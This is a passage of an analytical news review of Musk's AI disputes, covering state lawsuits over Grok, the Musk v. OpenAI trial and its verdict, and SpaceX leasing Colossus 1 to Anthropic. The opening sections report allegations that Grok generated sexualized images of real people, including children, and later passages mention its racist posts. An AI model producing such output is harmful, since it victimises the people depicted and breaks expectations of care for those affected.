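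Virginia also cites xAI's published prompts as evidence against it. In them, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that someone is underage. xAI promised to publish its prompts after the South Africa episode, and doing so has given outsiders evidence about two later failures. The company, now called SpaceXSI, responded that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police.

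New Mexico followed on December 1 with an 83-page complaint in a state court in Santa Fe. It names Musk personally along with xAI, X and SpaceX, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualized images of New Mexicans, including real children, without their consent. Bot Mutiny reported that the state wants the companies to give up profits and pay $5,000 for each willful violation. In January, New Mexico had joined other states in a letter, published by the Michigan Attorney General (2026), asking xAI how it would stop Grok from making such images and remove the existing ones.

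New Mexico still has to prove these allegations. The most serious is that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the companies that Grok was prone to producing such material. The state's announcement gives no dates for those warnings. If they came before December 2025, xAI knew the risk when it released the image tools to everyone on X. Later warnings would support only the less serious claim that xAI was slow to respond.

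## The OpenAI lawsuit and Musk's claims about AI safety

On February 29, 2024, Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court for breach of contract. He alleged that he, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, had agreed to found an open-source nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. He claimed that the defendants "set the Founding Agreement aflame" in 2023. According to Axios' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over breach of contract*, his main grievances were that OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret and had become a "de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft.

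OpenAI denied that any such agreement existed. Its lawyers called it "a fiction Musk has conjured" in a court filing quoted by Fortune (2024). On March 5 the company also published some of Musk's old emails. In them he agrees that OpenAI should raise more money and gradually move away from open-source releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI uses Musk's emails to challenge his lawsuit* (2024). The emails badly weaken his complaint about secrecy but do less damage to his complaint about Microsoft, since a donor can agree that a charity needs more money and still object to the terms of the funding.

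### The memos of March 2024

Axios published Fried's story on OpenAI's internal response, *Memos* (2024), the day after Musk sued. It draws on two messages to employees, one from Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, and a follow-up from Altman, who told staff that "the attacks will keep coming".

Kwon answered three of Musk's claims. The first was that GPT-4 was already AGI. This mattered because, by Musk's account, Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. Kwon replied that GPT-4 could do small tasks in many jobs, but that people still did overwhelmingly more of the economy's work. He defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system capable enough to devise novel solutions to longstanding challenges", and said GPT-4 couldn't do that.

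Kwon responded to the charge that OpenAI had abandoned its mission by arguing that selling access to its models served that mission, because sales attracted capital and let the company put guardrails on how people used the technology. He also wrote that OpenAI, not Microsoft, chose OpenAI's research and products, and that the two companies competed for customers.

Kwon's rebuttal about AGI was the strongest, since anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could see how much GPT-4 got wrong. His rebuttal about Microsoft is harder to accept on his word, because a company can choose all its own projects and still depend on an investor that pays for the computers. Kwon also told employees that government agencies had asked OpenAI for information after the board fired and rehired Altman in November 2023, and that the company was cooperating.

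### The $97.4 billion bid

On February 10, 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. Fried interviewed Altman the next day at the AI Action Summit in Paris. In Axios' *OpenAI is not for sale, CEO Sam Altman says*, he called Musk "a competitor who is not able to beat us in the market" and described the bid as the latest of many attempts to take control of OpenAI. He had already replied to the bid on X by offering to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion.

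The bid came at an awkward time for OpenAI, which had confirmed in December that it planned to separate its business from the nonprofit board that oversaw it. The nonprofit would have to receive a fair price for what it gave up, and Altman told Axios that the board had not yet settled on a valuation. A public offer of $97.4 billion would make a much lower valuation hard to defend.

Musk said he made the bid because he wanted OpenAI to be open-source and focused on safety again. His lawyer argued that the charity should at least get full value if Altman insisted on a for-profit company. Two days after the bid, Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI's board kept the nonprofit in charge. That offer fits his stated aims, but the list of buyers fits them less well because it included xAI, which was itself a for-profit company and would have gained control of its main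 competitor.

Neither of Fried's stories includes a reply from Musk. The stories are good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders told their employees and the public, but judging whether Musk had a case requires looking at the trial.

### The case that reached the jury

Musk withdrew the state suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. Later that year he added Microsoft as a defendant, accusing it of helping OpenAI breach its duties. On the eve of the trial he dropped his claims that OpenAI had defrauded him personally, as KQED's *How to Unscramble an Omelet in Silicon Valley* reported.

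That left two claims. Breach of charitable trust means, roughly, using a charity's assets for something other than its purpose. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. The jury therefore didn't need to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI, a question that had taken up much of Kwon's memo.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, on April 28, 2026, with Musk as the first witness. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he said. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* reports that he wanted the court to change OpenAI's structure, remove Altman and Brockman, and award damages, which he said should go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. OpenAI replied that it had spent his $38 million in donations "exactly as intended". Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, said Musk had objected to OpenAI's structure only after ChatGPT succeeded.

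Several people at Axios covered the trial. Axios' April 30, 2026, edition, which Fried introduced, leads with Musk's testimony and names no other writer for the item. But *Musk's OpenAI lawsuit testimony reveals conflicting statements and profit motives*, a page on the news aggregator PulseAugur, credits the web version to Megan Morrone, who also edited the newsletter. The report on the closing arguments in the May 18 edition has no byline, and Fried may have written it.

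Fried's clearest contribution is a WBUR radio interview from May 11, 2026, *What does Elon Musk want out legal battle with OpenAI?*, in which she discussed Musk's aims as the trial entered its final week.

### Musk on the danger of AI

Morrone reports on Musk's testimony in Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. Musk told the court that AI might end up "killing us all" if people out to make money controlled it. He said people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". Explaining how he had come to worry, he said OpenAI wouldn't exist if Google co-founder Larry Page hadn't called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who puts humans ahead of a possibly sentient AI. He testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and that he had raised the subject with so many people that his brother called it "a buzzkill".

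When Musk launched xAI, he expected a "maximally curious" machine to protect people, but in court he attributed the danger to AI developers' finances. This newer theory rests on a more familiar idea, that a company that needs revenue has more reason than a nonprofit to release a model before it has finished testing it. But a nonprofit can also rush, out of ambition or fear of a competitor, and OpenAI's founders were in a hurry from the start to reach AGI before Google.

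Money is the bigger difficulty. Musk wrote in a 2018 email to Altman that "even raising several hundred million won't be enough" (O'Brien, 2026, *The OpenAI trial offered clues but no verdict*). If frontier AI costs billions and investors expect a return, anyone proposing a lab without that obligation has to explain who would pay for it. Governments or very rich donors could, though Musk himself gave $38 million.

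Musk also had to acknowledge that xAI is a for-profit company. Axios reported that he didn't have to elaborate because SpaceX, which had recently acquired xAI, was in a "quiet period", when US securities rules limit what a company can say before it sells shares to the public. Running a for-profit lab doesn't make his argument wrong, but by his own test, xAI can't be safe either.

In July 2026 Musk said that rival labs should review one another's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). For-profit labs could accept this check, but it is hard to reconcile with the view he gave under oath, since most of the reviewers would be companies trying to make money from AI.

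The trial tested very little of this. On Musk's third day of testimony, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers stopped him from talking about catastrophe and extinction, which she said were outside the scope of the case. She also told the lawyers she suspected a number of people "do not want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands". Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reported both remarks, in an edition of the newsletter that Mills opened.

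### The cross-examination

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, challenged Musk's motives rather than his fears about AGI. In his opening statement, he told jurors that Musk wanted in 2017 to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company with himself in charge, and then merge it with Tesla. According to WYSU (2026), Savitt said the other founders would not "turn the keys of artificial intelligence over to one person". Documents from the time support part of this account. In 2017, OpenAI's executives feared that Musk "could become a dictator", and they sent him an email headed "honest thoughts", to which he replied, "I've had enough."

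Savitt also asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the Obama meeting was about AI safety. When he asked what Musk knew of OpenAI's safety protocols, Musk answered that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe. Savitt then asked about OpenAI's "safety card". Musk smiled and said, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?"

Savitt meant a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. xAI publishes similar documents, which it calls model cards, so an Ars Technica article, reposted as TagTeam's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, counted the exchange as an embarrassing admission. That reading is a little harsh, because "safety card" is an informal name and Musk may have been mocking it. His previous answer was more damaging because, when asked what OpenAI does to make its models safe, he replied with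 a general rule about profit.

Axios noted that nobody had yet directly raised Grok's racist posts or its sexualized images of adults and children. It suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft might be saving the subject for later, or avoiding it because the law on chatbots' behavior is so unsettled. The second explanation is plausible because both companies run chatbots and would not want a court to hold developers responsible for everything their models produce.

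Savitt came closest when he suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material. Musk replied that reading such material doesn't necessarily make you racist or sexist. That is true of people, but it is an odd defense from Musk, who had proposed rewriting all human knowledge because models learned from "garbage".

Grok's training also came up on April 30, when Musk seemed to admit that xAI "partly" trains its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. He suggested that all AI companies do this with their competitors' models. In *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles* (Ostrovsky, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says he would find it "pretty surprising" if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind did. Musk had told a jury that OpenAI couldn't be trusted to build AI while his own company was training on the outputs of OpenAI's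 models.

The same day, his lawyers opened the door to evidence about the $97.4 billion bid by failing to object to a document. The judge paused the trial to question them about it, according to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026).

### OpenAI's leaders on the stand

Brockman's testimony helped Musk more. He agreed he had supported the original promise to develop AI free from the need for financial returns, and acknowledged his stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm might now be worth more than $20 billion, perhaps closer to $30 billion.

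Altman testified on May 12 that it was difficult to "wrap my head around" the idea that he had tried to steal a charity. He argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop powerful AI safely. He said Musk had wanted profit and control, and wanted the control to pass to his children after his death. Axios reported the testimony in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, which does not name its writer. A shorter version ran in Axios' May 13, 2026, edition, which Mills opened.

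Musk's lawyers spent much of the cross-examination on Altman's honesty. They cited criticism from former colleagues, including Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer. She had testified that Altman lied to her about the company's safety standards, according to a Reuters report that Axios summarized on May 7, 2026. The lawyers also brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a financial stake, such as the fusion company Helion. Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

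Murati's testimony was more relevant to safety than most of what Musk said because it concerned how OpenAI had handled its safety standards, but the jury never had to decide whether to believe her.

### Too late to sue

In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said that OpenAI's executives had used a charity for personal gain. OpenAI answered that Musk's donations came without specific conditions and that it was still pursuing its mission. OpenAI and Microsoft also argued that Musk's own misconduct should bar him from winning and that he had sued too late (Axios' May 18, 2026, edition).

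The last of these decided the case. On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed the deadline. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Ostrovsky gives the time limit as three years. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so the question was roughly what he knew, or should have known, by August 2021. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019. Washington Post reporter Gerrit De Vynck told PBS that the judge held a trial because the two sides disagreed about when Musk learned of the changes. Musk testified that he had been too busy to follow them closely and had read only the first page of some documents OpenAI sent him. The 2017 discussions weakened his case because they suggested that he didn't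 mind a for-profit OpenAI if he ran it, and made it harder to believe that its later structure surprised him.

The verdict form covered only timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict neither clears OpenAI nor supports the claim that it did. Musk nevertheless wrote that Altman and Brockman had certainly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when.

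Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge", in a post quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. His chances look poor. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, said in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* that appeals on such grounds are very rare because the deadline is usually a clear rule. Appeals courts also seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact, such as what Musk knew and when.

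Mills, not Fried, wrote Axios's closing analysis, *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. She argued that the trial had shown an industry driven by money, power and personal rivalry. "Does anybody really believe that love of humanity is driving any of this?" asked Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter that Musk signed. The founders' emails and Brockman's stake support much of her argument. The claim that the entire industry "lost" is more doubtful, since Mills herself concluded that Altman came out stronger. Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer, told her that the court had left open how far a nonprofit may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public.

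### Renting computers to Anthropic

During the trial, Musk made a deal with Anthropic, OpenAI's biggest competitor. Fried was at Anthropic's developer conference on May 6, the day the companies announced the deal. Her Axios author page lists the May 7 story about it, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*.

SpaceX agreed to lease Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity. xAI had already moved its work to a newer site, Colossus 2. Anthropic also expressed interest in working with SpaceX on data centers in orbit. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic* gives the price as roughly $1.25 billion a month through 2029.

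Three months earlier, Musk had told Anthropic that its AI "hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men", and called this "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Anthropic AI Models 'Evil' Amid Race Posts*). Now he said he had spent time with Anthropic's senior people and been impressed, and that "no one set off my evil detector". His view of their intentions didn't answer his earlier accusation, which was about how the model treated people.

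The financial explanation in Fried's story is more convincing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 they were growing at a rate of 80 times a year. Anthropic badly needed more computers, and SpaceX had too many. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Axios that Grok's user base "never grew into" Colossus 1. Leasing it out would bring in revenue and spare SpaceX a multibillion-dollar write-down just before it sold shares to the public. Fried also cited a report in The Information that xAI was using only 11 percent of its chips' potential, but cautioned that low demand might not be the only reason.

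Spite toward Altman may have helped lead Musk to sign the deal. Ben Pouladian, who does market research on technology, wrote, "Enemy of my enemy is a compute partner," and Fried's story likewise says the deal let Musk "stick it to" Altman. But that is a guess about Musk's feelings, and the idle chips would have given him a reason to sign whatever he thought of Altman.

Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could take its computers back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release contained no such clause. If the contract does contain one, and Musk decides what counts as harm, he would have the kind of personal control over another company's AI that OpenAI's founders refused to give him in 2017.

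On July 9, 2026, after an X user remarked that Musk could "kill" Anthropic by cutting it off, Musk replied that he would never do so in a way that hurt it badly, because "that's not my style", and added, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic." Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reports that he had said in September 2025 that winning was never a possible outcome for Anthropic, and that he now called it the leader in AI. He did not mention having called its models evil.
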